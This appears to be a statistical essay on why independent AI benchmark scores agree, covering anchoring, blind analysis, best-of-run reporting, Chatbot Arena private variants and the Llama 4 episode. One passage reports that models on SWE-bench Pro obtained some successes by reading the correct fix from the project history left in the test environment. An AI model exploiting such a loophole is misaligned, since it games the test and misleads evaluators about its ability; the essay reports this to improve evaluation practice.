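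### The charge of the electron after Millikan

The best-known story of this kind in physics is about Robert Millikan, who measured the electron's charge by watching charged drops of oil. His 1913 value had an error bar of 0.2%, and the American Physical Society quotes the historian Gerald Holton as saying that no other experiment improved on it for a decade. His value was about 0.6% too low, mainly because he used the wrong figure for the viscosity of air.

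In *Cargo Cult Science*, a graduation address at Caltech, the physicist Richard Feynman (1974) said that each measurement after Millikan's was a little higher than the one before, until the values settled at the right level. He said physicists who got a number far above Millikan's looked for a reason why it might be wrong, while those who got a number near his didn't look so hard. Feynman described anchoring clearly but cited no measurements to support his account.

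SciPython's *Measurements of the electron charge over time* (2021) collects the published values that its author could trace. The table gives a selection, in units of 10⁻¹⁹ coulombs. The modern value is 1.6022.

| Year | Experimenters | Method | Published value | Stated standard errors from the modern value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1913 | Millikan | Oil drop | 1.5920 ± 0.0030 | 3.4 below |
| 1928 | Wadlund | X-ray | 1.5924 ± 0.0023 | 4.3 below |
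| 1929 | Bäcklin | X-ray | 1.5988 ± 0.0048 | 0.7 below |
| 1931 | Bearden | X-ray | 1.6031 ± 0.0010 | 0.9 above |
| 1935 | Bearden | X-ray | 1.6023 ± 0.0002 | 0.7 above |
| 1936 | Bäcklin and Flemberg | Oil drop | 1.5850 ± 0.0027 | 6.4 below |
| 1936 | Kellström | Oil drop | 1.6071 ± 0.0037 | 1.3 above |

These values stay near Millikan's until 1928 and pass the modern value by 1931, rather than creeping upwards as Feynman described. By then, physicists had begun to use X-ray methods that avoid the viscosity problem. The two oil-drop results from 1936 are far apart, and one is lower than Millikan's. SciPython finds only two experiments without oil drops that seem tied to Millikan's low value, and the error bar of one (Bäcklin's, in 1929) includes the modern value. Wadlund's result fits Feynman's story best, since he used a different method and still almost reproduced Millikan's number. But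 we can't tell from a list of published values what Wadlund did before publishing, and this list may be incomplete.

### Better-documented cases of expectation bias

Monwhea Jeng's *A selected history of expectation bias in physics* describes a more convincing example. In 1915 Albert Einstein and Wander de Haas measured a property of the electron called the g-factor. Their theory predicted 1, and they obtained 1.02 ± 0.10. The correct value is about 2. Around the same time, the American physicist Samuel Barnett got 2.0 and 2.3 in two sets of experiments. After hearing of Einstein and de Haas's result, he repeated his work and reported a value between 1.1 and 1.4, which was less accurate than his original results.

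The historian Peter Galison suggests that Einstein and de Haas may have corrected the errors that pushed their value up but not those that pushed it down. Jeng describes a similar case, the first measurement of the pressure of light, which agreed with theory to within 1%. When others later corrected several mistakes in the calculation, the discrepancy grew to 10%. The original experimenters would probably have checked their arithmetic more carefully if the mistakes had made the agreement worse.

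Statistical underdispersion also appeared in physicists' measurements of the ratio between the theoretical unit of electrical resistance and the unit kept by the US National Bureau of Standards. This ratio should be exactly 1 if all calibrations are correct. Given the stated error bars, the chance of the results being so close to 1 was one in 200. Jeng takes this as a sign that the experimenters, knowing the right answer, had somehow biased their work towards it. They may instead have overestimated their errors, although that would be unusual for physicists.

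### Later measurements and earlier error bars

*Assessing uncertainty in physical constants* (Henrion and Fischhoff, 1986) found that physicists had consistently underestimated their errors for every constant it studied except the ratio. Measurements of the speed of light clustered around one value for years, which could make them look reassuringly consistent, and then jumped to another value, often many error bars away.

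Bailey (2016), in *Not Normal*, examined the problem on a much larger scale, with 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities. He took every pair of measurements of the same quantity and divided the difference between them by their combined standard error:

$$z_{ij} = \frac{|x_i - x_j|}{\sqrt{u_i^2 + u_j^2}}$$

Here *x* is a measured value and *u* is its standard error. If the standard errors were accurate and the measurement errors followed a bell curve, *z* would exceed 2 in about 5% of pairs and exceed 5 in fewer than one in a million.

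| | Pairs with *z* above 2 | Pairs with *z* above 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected from the bell curve | 4.6% | 0.00006% |
| Particle physics | 16% | 2.4% |
| Medical research | 18% | 2.0% |
| Comparisons between laboratories | 35% | 12% |

In the last group, many laboratories measured the same sample or standard without knowing the expected value or one another's results, and they disagreed the most. This is consistent with the idea that knowing earlier results makes physicists and medical researchers agree more, but it doesn't prove it, because the laboratories also measured different kinds of things than those researchers did.

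Bailey has more direct evidence from publication dates. Physics measurements published close together were more likely to agree than those published further apart, while medical measurements showed no such pattern. He concludes that either expectations or common methods must have influenced the physics results. Which one it was can't be determined from the dates alone, and pollsters faced the same difficulty in 2024.

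His findings also mean that a null model based on stated error bars, like the coin-flip model of repeated answers, can predict too little spread and so miss herding. The Birge ratio, which statisticians use to compare observed and stated spread more formally, has the same weakness.

### Blind analysis

Physicists developed a remedy that doesn't require proof of herding. In a *blind analysis*, researchers hide the result from themselves until they have finalized their method, so they can't keep adjusting the method until the answer looks right.

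Jeng describes William Fairbank's group, which was looking for free quarks, particles whose charge should be one third of an electron's. The group measured charges of −0.343, 0.001 and +0.328 on small metal spheres, in excellent agreement with the theory. Other experimenters found no free quarks, and critics suspected that expectations had influenced the complicated calculations. The group therefore added a random number to the original data and redid the calculations without knowing the number. They revealed and subtracted it only after everything was finished. The charges came out at +0.189 and +0.253, which matched neither the quark theory nor any other major theory.

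An AI evaluator could do much the same by having a colleague add a secret number between −10 and +10 to every total score the harness displays. The evaluator could still look for empty answers, broken connections and misread formats, but couldn't tell whether a correction had brought the score closer to the developer's figure. Once the evaluator had settled the prompt, the scoring rule and the number of runs, the colleague would reveal the number. This would prevent even well-meant anchoring, but it wouldn't remove a shared error such as a wrong answer key.

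### Choosing a null model for AI scores

An accusation of herding is reliable only if its null model is sound, and an analyst of AI evaluations could easily repeat the mistake in Silver's calculation. Suppose ten honest evaluators each run the example model once on the same 198 questions. An analyst who expected a standard deviation of 2.9 points, instead of the correct 1.4, would calculate that the chance of such close agreement was about one in a hundred. With twenty evaluators, the calculated chance would fall to about one in 6,000, so collecting more results would only make the analyst more confident in a false accusation.

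To avoid this, the analyst needs to know how each evaluator ran the test, just as Wolfers needed to know how many pollsters weighted by past vote. The analyst should also recalculate the odds under other plausible assumptions. In the polling dispute, lowering voters' assumed loyalty from 95% to 90% made an unremarkable result look suspicious.

AAPOR could go beyond this arithmetic because it had 2,631 polls from 2024, many released close together, and raw data from some of the firms. It also had election results, which showed the error that the polls shared. A typical AI model has only a few independent scores on any benchmark, and nothing like an election result to check them against.

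## Why do separate evaluators of one model report similar scores?

Evaluators rarely run a test in the same way, but on GPQA Diamond this seems to matter little. Developers' scores match Epoch AI's, and gpt-oss stayed between 74% and 80% when Epoch varied the prompt and temperature. The test's small size only partly explains why those differences weren't significant, because every setting used the same 198 questions and so shared the noise that comes from the choice of questions. Epoch also found that repeated runs of one unchanged implementation varied by about as much, which is more convincing evidence that the setup matters little.

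Tests of agents are much more sensitive to the evaluator's setup. An agent runs on a *scaffold*, software that gives the model instructions and tools, carries out its commands and returns the results. On SWE-bench Verified, changing the scaffold moved GPT-5's score by up to 11% and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15%. Epoch adds that weaker models depend more on the scaffold.

Scores also depend on how the evaluator connects to the model. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, reports a 23-point difference on tau-bench, a test of customer-service agents, between its own programming interface and the standard one. Epoch also ran GPQA Diamond on several open models through different hosts, the companies that serve a model online, and every model's score varied by host. Some hosts rejected requests when too many arrived at once, and others allowed shorter answers than they advertised. Epoch retried a failed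 request up to three times and then marked the question wrong, so these faults lowered scores. Another fault produced false agreement between scores, because Amazon's host never received the setting for how hard gpt-oss should reason. The model therefore performed the same at all three levels.

### Shared questions and shared software

Evaluators who use the same questions share the noise that comes from the choice of questions, but on agent tests the question sets are often only roughly the same. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, OpenAI ran only 477 of the benchmark's 500 tasks for two of its models because of technical problems, while Epoch uses 484. If a model solved 75% of 477 tasks and would have failed the other 23, it would score 71.6% on the full set.

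Using the same scaffold brings evaluators' scores closer together, even on a sensitive test. The team behind SWE-bench compares models in mini-SWE-agent, an open-source scaffold with little more than a command line. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), an independent company's leaderboard, uses the same scaffold for nearly all its results. In the official results from February 2026, which the programmer Simon Willison reproduced, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 76.8% and Gemini 3 Flash 75.8%. Vals AI got 76.4% and 75.0%. But according to There's AI For That's *SWE-bench Verified*, a list of published scores, Anthropic had reported 80.9% for Opus 4.5, its own model, which is more than four points above both outside scores. The close match between the outside scores is good evidence that both evaluators ran mini-SWE-agent properly, but it doesn't show what the model could do with better tools.

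### The same answers under different rules

In *Rollout Cards*, Masters, Liu and Albrecht (2026) isolated the last step of an evaluation by rescoring existing model outputs, changing only the scoring rule.

| Test | Choice of rule | Change in score (points) |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming) | How to extract and run the code | 0.6 |
| GPQA (science questions) | How to extract the answer | 1.0 |
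| BrowseComp (web research) | Whether a fixed rule or an AI judge compares answers | 4.2 |
| τ-bench (customer service) | Whether to grade the final database or the steps taken | 16.9 |
| MLE-Bench (machine-learning contests) | Whether success means beating the median or winning gold | 20.9 |

The gap in the last row is larger than evaluators' usual disagreements, since few would confuse beating the median with winning gold. The τ-bench result is more worrying, because both rules are reasonable and the choice between them reversed the order of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On GPQA, the answer is a single letter, so most graders read it the same way, which helps explain why developers and Epoch agree so well on that test.

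Separate evaluators don't always get similar scores on multiple-choice benchmarks. Masters and colleagues cite the older model LLaMA-65B, which scored 63.7% on MMLU with one group's code and 48.8% with another's because the two used different prompts and extracted answers differently.

Sharing an AI judge can have a similar effect. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, the choice of judge can shift scores on DRACO, a test of research reports, by 10 to 25 points without changing the ranking. Anthropic replaced the original judge because it was no longer available, and warns readers not to compare its scores directly with the published ones. Evaluators who use the same judge avoid this source of disagreement, but their scores also share the judge's errors.

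Readers often can't tell how an evaluator counted failed or skipped runs. Masters and colleagues inspected 50 popular code repositories for testing and training models, and none reported the number of these runs beside the headline score. In most cases the software dropped failures without a visible count. On SWE-bench Verified, the gap between two agents that used the same version of GPT-4o was 15.6 points when missing answers counted as failures, but 13.3 points when only submitted answers counted.

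Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) found two SWE-bench Verified scores, about ten points apart, for nominally the same model, and couldn't tell which to cite after an afternoon's reading. For *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, they then graded twelve benchmark papers from 0 to 1 on how fully each described its evaluations. Eight papers on agents averaged 0.38, against 0.66 for four on simpler tests. One person did all the grading in a single pass, so these figures are rough. Without a full description of each evaluation, an analyst who finds two close agent scores can't know whether the evaluators shared a setup or got similar results from different ones.

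### Averages and copied figures

According to Epoch, evaluators usually run GPQA Diamond between 8 and 32 times and publish the average. Anthropic averaged 25 runs to get 93.6% for Opus 4.8. If answer noise makes up half the variance, the scores of two evaluators who each averaged 25 runs with the same setup would differ by only about 0.3 points on average.

Some scores agree because both publications contain the same measurement. Anthropic takes competitors' scores from their developers' documents or from leaderboards. Its table for Opus 4.8 gives Gemini 3.1 Pro 80.6% on SWE-bench Verified, which is also the self-reported figure that There's An AI For That lists. Treating the two as separate results would count one evaluation twice.

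### A model of anchoring

All of these causes could operate even if evaluators never saw one another's results before testing. Anchoring, however, requires a known number to aim at, such as the published scores that evaluators try to reproduce when they test a host. They naturally investigate a result that looks wrong and accept one that looks right.

A simple model shows what this does to the results. Suppose that an evaluator's runs follow a bell curve around the true score, and call its standard deviation one unit. The evaluator reruns the test until a result lies within one unit of the developer's published number, then publishes that result. If the published number is *d* units too high, the average error of the published reruns is:

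$$\text{average error} = \frac{\varphi(d-1)-\varphi(d+1)}{\Phi(d+1)-\Phi(d-1)}$$

Here *φ* is the height of the standard bell curve at a given point, and *Φ* is the share of the area under the curve to the left of that point. The denominator is the chance that a run is close enough to publish.

| Error in the developer's number | Average error of the evaluators' results | Spread of their results | Average number of runs needed |
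|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.54 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0.72 | 0.50 | 2.1 |
| 2 | 1.51 | 0.42 | 6.4 |

All values in the table except the number of runs are in units of the run-to-run standard deviation. When the developer's number is right, anchoring doesn't distort the evaluators' average, but it cuts the spread of their results to about half of what it would otherwise be. When the developer's number is one standard deviation too high, the evaluators reproduce most of the error and agree slightly more closely than when the number is right.

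For the example model that averages 78.3% on 198 questions, one unit is 1.4 points. If the developer published 79.7%, anchored evaluators would report 79.3% on average, with a standard deviation of only 0.7 points. Ten evaluators who each published their first run would typically average within half a point of the true score, while ten anchored evaluators would average a full point too high, and adding a hundred more anchored evaluators wouldn't reduce that error.

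A developer who runs an evaluation once and publishes the result will be at least one unit too high about one time in six, and a developer who reports the best of several runs will be too high more often. Evaluators reproduce less of this error if they limit their reruns. If they allow themselves a single rerun and publish the second result whatever it is, a developer's error of one unit makes them 0.34 units too high on average, instead of 0.72 when they rerun until their score is close to the developer's. Accepting a wider range of scores also reduces the average error, to 0.28 units for evaluators who accept anything within two units of the developer's score and rerun as often as necessary.

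Rerunning a small test can produce a score that matches a published one by chance. Princeton HAL's *SWE-bench Verified Mini*, a leaderboard for a cut-down version of the benchmark, includes two runs of the same agent with Claude Opus 4.1, which scored 54% and 68%. Suppose a developer had announced 68% and an outside evaluator got 54% first, then 68%. The evaluator would probably suspect a fault after the first run and feel reassured by the second, although both were equally valid. Cost limits such reruns, since HAL's two runs averaged $1,351 each.

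### Why evaluators should still check known scores

Evaluators have good reason to investigate a score far below the developer's. It is often the first sign of a broken connection or a badly written answer extractor, and ignoring it would mean publishing an error. But if the developer's score is itself wrong, checking against it finds only the bugs that push scores in one direction.

Suppose a model's correct score is 80%. Half of the outside evaluators set up the test correctly and get 80%. A quarter use a host that cuts off long answers and get 76%, and a quarter leave a loophole that lets the model find some answers and get 84%. The developer left the same loophole and published 84%. Evaluators who get less than 84% look for a bug. Those at 76% find one, fix it and get 80%, while those at 80% find nothing and publish anyway. Those at 84% don't look for a bug because their score matches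 the developer's.

Every correction fixed a real error, and three quarters of the evaluators now have the right answer instead of half. But the group's average has risen from the correct 80% to 81%, while the standard deviation has fallen from 2.8 points to 1.7. If the developer had correctly published 80%, the same checks would have exposed both bugs.

CafeF's *Khi điểm số AI không còn nói lên tất cả* (2026), a Vietnamese news article, describes a loophole that the company Datacurve found in SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark related to SWE-bench Verified. The test environment contained each project's full history, including the correct fix. Datacurve attributed about 25% of Claude Opus 4.6's successes and 18% of Opus 4.7's to reading the answer there. Evaluators who used that environment unchanged would have shared the error, and comparing their scores wouldn't have revealed it.

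The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, found this loophole during its first large-scale runs and closed it. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* also documents a check against known scores. CAIS ran three versions of GPT-5.4 in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold, and compared the results with OpenAI's:

| Model | OpenAI's score (%) | CAIS, in Codex (%) | CAIS, in Terminus-2 (%) |
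|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 57.7 | 54.7 | 50.5 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 54.4 | 50.7 | 38.3 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 52.4 | 52.1 | 37.4 |

CAIS says this reproduces OpenAI's numbers, although two of the three scores are still at least three points lower. An evaluator determined to match them would have kept trying. CAIS then used Terminus-2, a plainer scaffold, to compare models from different companies, even though it put the GPT-5.4 scores much further from OpenAI's. With the same scaffold, CAIS got 51.4% for Claude Opus 4.5, almost identical to Anthropic's 51.6%, and 56.7% for Opus 4.6, 3.3 points above Anthropic's figure. So checking against known scores doesn't seem to have pulled the final results towards them.

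### Freezing the setup

An evaluator can prevent anchoring by freezing the scaffold, prompt, temperature, answer length, number of runs and rule for failed requests before reading the developer's score. If the evaluator later finds a bug, they can fix it and publish the scores from before and after the fix.

An evaluator can look for bugs as long as the search doesn't depend on the score. Except in extreme cases, Epoch makes sure that no errors remain before it reports a public result, so its search ends when a run is free of errors, whether or not the score looks plausible. An evaluator who suspects a problem with a host can also send the same questions to the developer's own service and compare the answers, though Epoch notes that evaluators with private questions may not want to share them with a developer.

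Developers usually announce scores on the day they release a model, so outside evaluators can hardly avoid seeing them. Evaluators could settle their setup on an older model, or add a secret offset to their results until the analysis is final, as physicists do in blind analysis. Neither method is perfect. A setup that worked well on last year's model may fail on a new one just when everyone wants a result. Epoch found that hosts served the recent GLM-4.6 noticeably worse than the established Qwen3.

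### Close matches and large gaps in 2026

Vals AI independently measured Claude Opus 5 at 97.0% on SWE-bench Verified, while Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) gives 96.0%, averaged over five trials. The difference is five tasks out of 500, although CafeF reported an exact match at 97%. All of Vals AI's scores are multiples of 0.2%, which suggests that it ran each task once. If it did, and if randomness in the model's answers accounts for half the variance in task scores, the gap between two such results would have a standard deviation of about 0.7 points, so a one-point gap is quite normal.

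The figures below show how much this varies across other models. The developers' figures for Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro come from Anthropic's system cards. The source for Fable 5 is Digital Applied (2026), which quotes Anthropic's card. The rest of the figures come from There's An AI For That. Vals AI ran every model in mini-SWE-agent.

| Model | Developer's score (%) | Vals AI's score (%) | Developer minus Vals AI |
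|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 80.9 | 76.4 | 4.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.8 | 78.2 | 2.6 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 80.2 | 74.2 | 6.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.6 | 78.8 | 1.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 87.6 | 82.0 | 5.6 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 80.4 | 68.8 | 11.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 88.6 | 88.6 | 0.0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 95 | 95.0 | 0.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.0 | 97.0 | −1.0 |

For models that score about 80%, answer noise should rarely separate the two columns by more than three points, so four of the gaps need another explanation. Different scaffolds are the obvious candidate. Vals AI acknowledges that a given model may do better with a different scaffold, but prefers to treat all models alike. But a company's own scaffold doesn't always help. In Vals AI's tests, Opus 4.8 fell from 88.6% to 85.8% in Anthropic's Claude Code, and GPT-5.5 fell from 82.6% to 76.4% in Codex.

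The three close matches at the bottom of the table may occur because strong models depend less on the scaffold, as Epoch found, and because scores near 100% have little room to differ. Vals AI has stopped running the test on new models because the scores have saturated. Anchoring is a less likely explanation, since an evaluator that adjusted its results to match developers' scores would probably not have published 68.8% for Qwen 3.7 Max. Memorised answers are another possibility, since a model that had seen the repairs in training could repeat them in any scaffold.

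On FrontierBench, a set of 74 technical tasks, the differences are about the size that chance should produce. Anthropic published its own results next to those of Harbor, an outside evaluation framework:

| Model | Harbor's score (%) | Anthropic's score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 43.3 | 44.4 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 33.8 | 33.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 21.1 | 18.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.4 | 37.5 |

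The average gap is 1.7 points, close to the roughly 1.9 points we would expect if both sides averaged five attempts at each task and answer noise made up half the variance. The gaps could easily have been larger, because the setups differed (Harbor ran GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, while Anthropic used mini-SWE-agent). Anthropic also discloses that its score for Opus 4.8 on ArxivMath, a test of research mathematics, was higher than the score that MathArena, which maintains the test, lists on its leaderboard, a discrepancy that a developer anchoring on the leaderboard would have removed.

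A much larger gap in CafeF's article, about ten points, comes from comparing different models. CafeF contrasted the 69.2% that Anthropic reported for Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro with 59.1%, the best score on the standardised leaderboard of Scale AI, the company that created the test. But according to Wombatech's *SWE-bench Pro*, a website that collects these scores, the 59.1% belongs to GPT-5.4. OpenAI reported 57.7% for GPT-5.4, so the outside score was 1.4 points higher than the developer's. CAIS got 54.7% and 50.5% for the same model, a 4.2-point difference that came from changing the scaffold.

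## Does reporting the best result narrow the spread?

Suppose a developer runs the example model ten times on the same 198 questions and publishes only the highest score. That score will usually be higher than the model's average. It will also vary less than the score from a single run, so if several developers did this with the same model, their published scores would be closer together than if each had published its first run.

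### The best of several runs

The example model averages 78.3%, and single runs have a standard deviation of 1.4 points. The best of ten runs falls below 78.3% only if all ten do, which happens about one time in a thousand. Developers who report the best of ten runs therefore almost never publish a score below the true average. Very high scores are still rare with ten attempts, so most published scores lie in a narrow band above that average.

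If single runs follow a bell curve, the chance that the best of *L* runs is no more than *x* standard deviations above the average is the chance that every run is:

$$P(\text{best} \le x) = \Phi(x)^L$$

This formula gives the average and spread of the published scores:

| Runs per developer | Average inflation (standard deviations) | Spread (standard deviations) | Inflation for the example model (points) | Spread for the example model (points) |
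|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.83 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.67 | 1.6 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.59 | 2.1 | 0.8 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 0.53 | 2.6 | 0.7 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.43 | 3.5 | 0.6 |

Each extra run adds less than the one before. It would take more than 500 runs to double the inflation that ten produce.

Averaging also narrows the spread, but it doesn't inflate the scores. If each developer reported the average of three runs, the scores would have a standard deviation of 0.8 points, the same as if each reported the best of ten. The averages would centre on 78.3%, and the best-of-ten scores on 80.4%.

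Selection narrows the spread only if nearly everyone selects to a similar degree. If half the evaluators publish the best of ten runs and the other half publish a single run, the standard deviation of the published scores is about 1.6 points, slightly more than if nobody had selected. If developers select and outside evaluators don't, the developers' scores should usually be higher. Epoch AI compared scores on GPQA Diamond and found no systematic gap of this kind, which suggests that best-of-ten reporting isn't common on that test.

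### Agreement on a displaced value

The statistician Gérard Biau studies a more extreme version of this problem in *The Random Analyst* (2026). He considers several independent studies, in each of which researchers collect new data, try many analyses and report the highest result. He assumes that every analysis would be right on average if the researchers chose it in advance, so any systematic error must come from searching for the highest result.

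In his numerical example, the true value is 0 and each study chooses among 2,981 analyses, each based on 100 observations. An analysis chosen in advance gives 0 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.100. The highest of the 2,981 results averages 0.354, with a standard deviation of 0.033. Two studies that each report their highest result agree about three times as closely as two that choose an analysis in advance, but both are about three and a half standard errors too high.

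The two teams have only a one in 2,981 chance of choosing the same analysis. They reached the same number by different methods because both looked for the highest number, so their agreement is less reassuring than it would normally be.

Averaging more studies would make the wrong estimate look more certain. The average of ten such studies would still be about 0.354, but its apparent standard error would fall to 0.032, putting the true value 11 standard errors away.

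For *L* unrelated analyses of *n* observations each, the error is roughly:

$$\text{error} \approx \sigma\sqrt{\frac{2\log L}{n}}$$

Here *σ* is the standard deviation of a single observation. The approximation gives 0.40 for Biau's example, a little above the exact 0.354. The error depends on the logarithm of the number of analyses, so that number has to grow exponentially with the sample size for the error to persist. If the number of analyses is fixed, more data eventually removes the error. Biau presents this model as a simple benchmark, since thousands of analyses are unlikely to have completely unrelated errors.

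### Stopping at a target

Biau proves something similar for researchers who try analyses in a fixed order and report the first one that reaches a threshold. With enough data, and enough analyses to make success almost certain, their reported results converge on the threshold, because results far above it are much rarer than results just above it.

The same thing can happen on a small test. Suppose each evaluator reruns the example model until it scores at least 80%. About one run in ten does, so this takes ten runs on average. The published scores average 80.7%, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. Stopping at a target produces more inflation and less spread than publishing the best of ten, for about the same number of runs. These evaluators accept any score that meets the target, whereas anchored evaluators also reject scores that are too high.

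Biau's studies each collect new data, whereas AI evaluators usually use the same questions, which can make their agreement even less informative. One of ten prompts might happen to suit the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond without being better for science questions in general. Evaluators who each tried all ten prompts would tend to choose that one and report the same inflated score. Because they agreed, both the prompt and the score would look well confirmed.

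### Selection with little effect on the spread

An evaluator might run a model once and try ten ways of scoring the same answers. A lucky run then raises all ten scores together, and choosing between them can't remove that luck or add to it. If every pair of scores has correlation *ρ*, Biau's formulas for the highest of them, in units of the ordinary standard error, are:

$$\text{inflation} = \sqrt{1-\rho}\;m_L \qquad \text{variance} = \rho + (1-\rho)\,v_L$$

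Here *m* and *v* are the average and variance of the highest of *L* unrelated results. With ten scores and a correlation of 0.5, the example model's score is 1.5 points too high on average, with a standard deviation of 1.1 points. With a correlation of 0.9, it is 0.7 points too high on average, and the standard deviation is 1.3 points, which is close to the standard deviation without selection.

Analyses that share many of their steps are correlated too. Biau considers a researcher who makes a series of either/or choices and keeps the combination with the highest result. Ten such choices give 1,024 combinations, but in his model the best of them is only about as inflated as the best of 100 unrelated analyses. The standard deviation of the best result is 60% of that of a single analysis, however many choices there are.

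The spread can also stay nearly the same when the researcher selects on something other than the final result. Suppose a developer tries ten equally good prompts on a quarter of the test questions, keeps the highest-scoring one, and uses it for the other questions. Luck inflates the score on the first quarter but not on the rest. The example model's full score would be 1.1 points too high on average, and its standard deviation would fall only from 1.4 to 1.3 points. Biau shows that, with enough candidates, even a weak link between what the researcher selects on and what they report can cause a large error without noticeably changing the spread.

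The direction of the search also affects the spread. If researchers pick their most extreme result, whether high or low, the results they report will be too high half the time and too low the other half, so they will disagree more than usual.

Biau concludes that unusually small spread is neither necessary nor sufficient for this kind of error. Studies that search thousands of analyses of a very large data set may agree closely and also be nearly right. He proposes a statistic that compares the spread between studies with what chance predicts, but it can't show that selection caused any difference.

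### Prompts for embedding models

Real evaluations provide better evidence that reporting the best result inflates scores than that it narrows their spread. One example comes from *embedding models*, which turn text into lists of numbers so that software can search or sort it by meaning. Many take a written instruction with the text. MTEB, a common benchmark for these models, uses one instruction per task, and developers may supply their own.

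In *One prompt is not enough*, Kostiuk and Enevoldsen (2026) had three language models write instructions for 11 tasks, then removed near-duplicates, which left about 40 per task. They ran six embedding models with every instruction and compared the results with the scores reported on MTEB.

Most models' reported scores tended to be above their median score with the new instructions. The variation between instructions was typically 2% to 6% of the score, but it reached 30% to 45% for some combinations of model and task. A developer could use this variation to climb the ranking. When Kostiuk and Enevoldsen gave bge-large its best instruction on every task and left the other five models with their defaults, it rose from fifth place to third.

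Scores above the median are only weak evidence that developers searched for good instructions. Trying two random instructions and keeping the better one would beat the median 75% of the time, but a developer who trained a model with a particular instruction could also expect that instruction to work better than most without any search. On three tasks, including classifying the sentiment of tweets, the BGE models' reported scores were near the bottom of the range, which would be unlikely if the developers had searched carefully for the best instruction.

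The models were also small, and all the tasks were in English. Still, the results show that one reported score can overstate how well a model does with a typical instruction. They don't show whether selection narrows the spread, since MTEB has at most one reported score for each model and task.

### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

On the website Chatbot Arena, users put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer, and the company LMArena turns the votes into ratings. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that developers could test several private versions of a model there and publish only one of the ratings. They counted 27 private versions tested by Meta and 10 by Google between January and March 2025. Several of the researchers, including Singh and Nan, worked for Cohere, whose models compete on Chatbot Arena.

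*The Leaderboard Illusion* describes a test of how much a developer could gain from luck, in which two identical copies of a Cohere model, Aya-Vision-8B, were submitted to LMArena. The copies got ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. As LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* points out, the margins of error overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise, but a developer who can publish the higher of two ratings benefits from that noise. If the margins, about 21 points either side, were 95% intervals, publishing the higher rating would add about 6 points on average.

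The two sides disagree more sharply about the effect of testing many versions. Singh and colleagues simulated this but gave inconsistent figures, with ten versions adding about 100 points in one place and 20 versions adding about 50 in another. LMArena objects that the simulation depends on an arbitrary choice of how much ratings vary. In LMArena's own simulation, 50 tests with 3,000 votes added only about 11 points.

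Under the best-of-several formula, the best of 50 equally good versions should score 2.25 standard errors too high on average, so LMArena's figure of 11 points implies a standard error of about 5 points. The margins for the identical copies imply a standard error of about 11 points, which would inflate the best score by 24 points. If the 27 versions that Meta tested were equally good, the inflation would be between 10 and 22 points, which is enough to change a model's rank but well below the largest figure in *The Leaderboard Illusion*.

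But real versions aren't equally good. Singh and colleagues submitted two different versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, which received ratings of 1059 and 1097. Some of that difference may be real. LMArena's technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, argues that the original simulation confuses real differences with noise, and that helping developers find their best version is part of a benchmark's job. This is a fair point if the developer then releases that version, in which case only the part of its rating that came from luck is inflation.

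LMArena also said that it publishes a score only for the model the developer releases. Willison replied that this ignores the main problem, because developers can still see all the private scores before choosing. The rule prevents developers from advertising the score of a version nobody can use, but they can still choose which version to release because of a lucky score.

This evidence is also about inflation. It comes from a single platform that publishes one rating for each model, so there is no spread among selected ratings of the same model to compare with the spread expected by chance.

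### Llama 4

Meta reported the best result in a different way when it released Llama 4 in April 2025. Its announcement, which Willison quotes, gave an Arena rating of 1417 for "an experimental chat version" of Llama 4 Maverick, but people who downloaded Maverick got another version.

After complaints, LMArena released more than 2,000 of the head-to-head comparisons behind the rating and said that Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". According to The Decoder (2025), the comparisons showed long, heavily formatted answers with many emoticons. LMArena then tested the public version, which AiNews reports did worse than several older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But the rules had not specifically forbidden customised versions, and heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that Meta had labelled the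 model as experimental.

Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit". He explained that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*.

Suppose a developer has five versions of a model that are equally good overall, but whose scores on each of six benchmarks vary independently with a standard deviation of 2 points. Reporting the highest score on each benchmark, whichever version it came from, adds 2.3 points to the developer's average. Choosing the version with the best average and reporting all its scores adds only 0.9 points.

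The Arena rating was too high for the version of Maverick that people could download. Voters preferred the experimental version's style, so new votes on it would probably have confirmed its high rating, and luck wasn't the main reason for the inflation. The episode also didn't narrow the spread, because it left two very different Arena results under the name Llama 4 Maverick.

### Scores that nobody reported

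Developers can also report results selectively by leaving out whole benchmarks. Lin and Lin (2026), in *Balance of Benchmarks*, collected 5,371 scores that developers had reported for 354 model configurations on 148 benchmarks. A complete table would have 52,392 scores, so about 90% are missing. A table of results from the independent company Artificial Analysis, covering 605 configurations and 14 benchmarks, was 64% complete.

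Most of the missing scores probably have innocent explanations. A benchmark may not have existed when the developer released the model, or may have been too expensive, too easy or irrelevant. The table can't show how many scores developers measured and then withheld.

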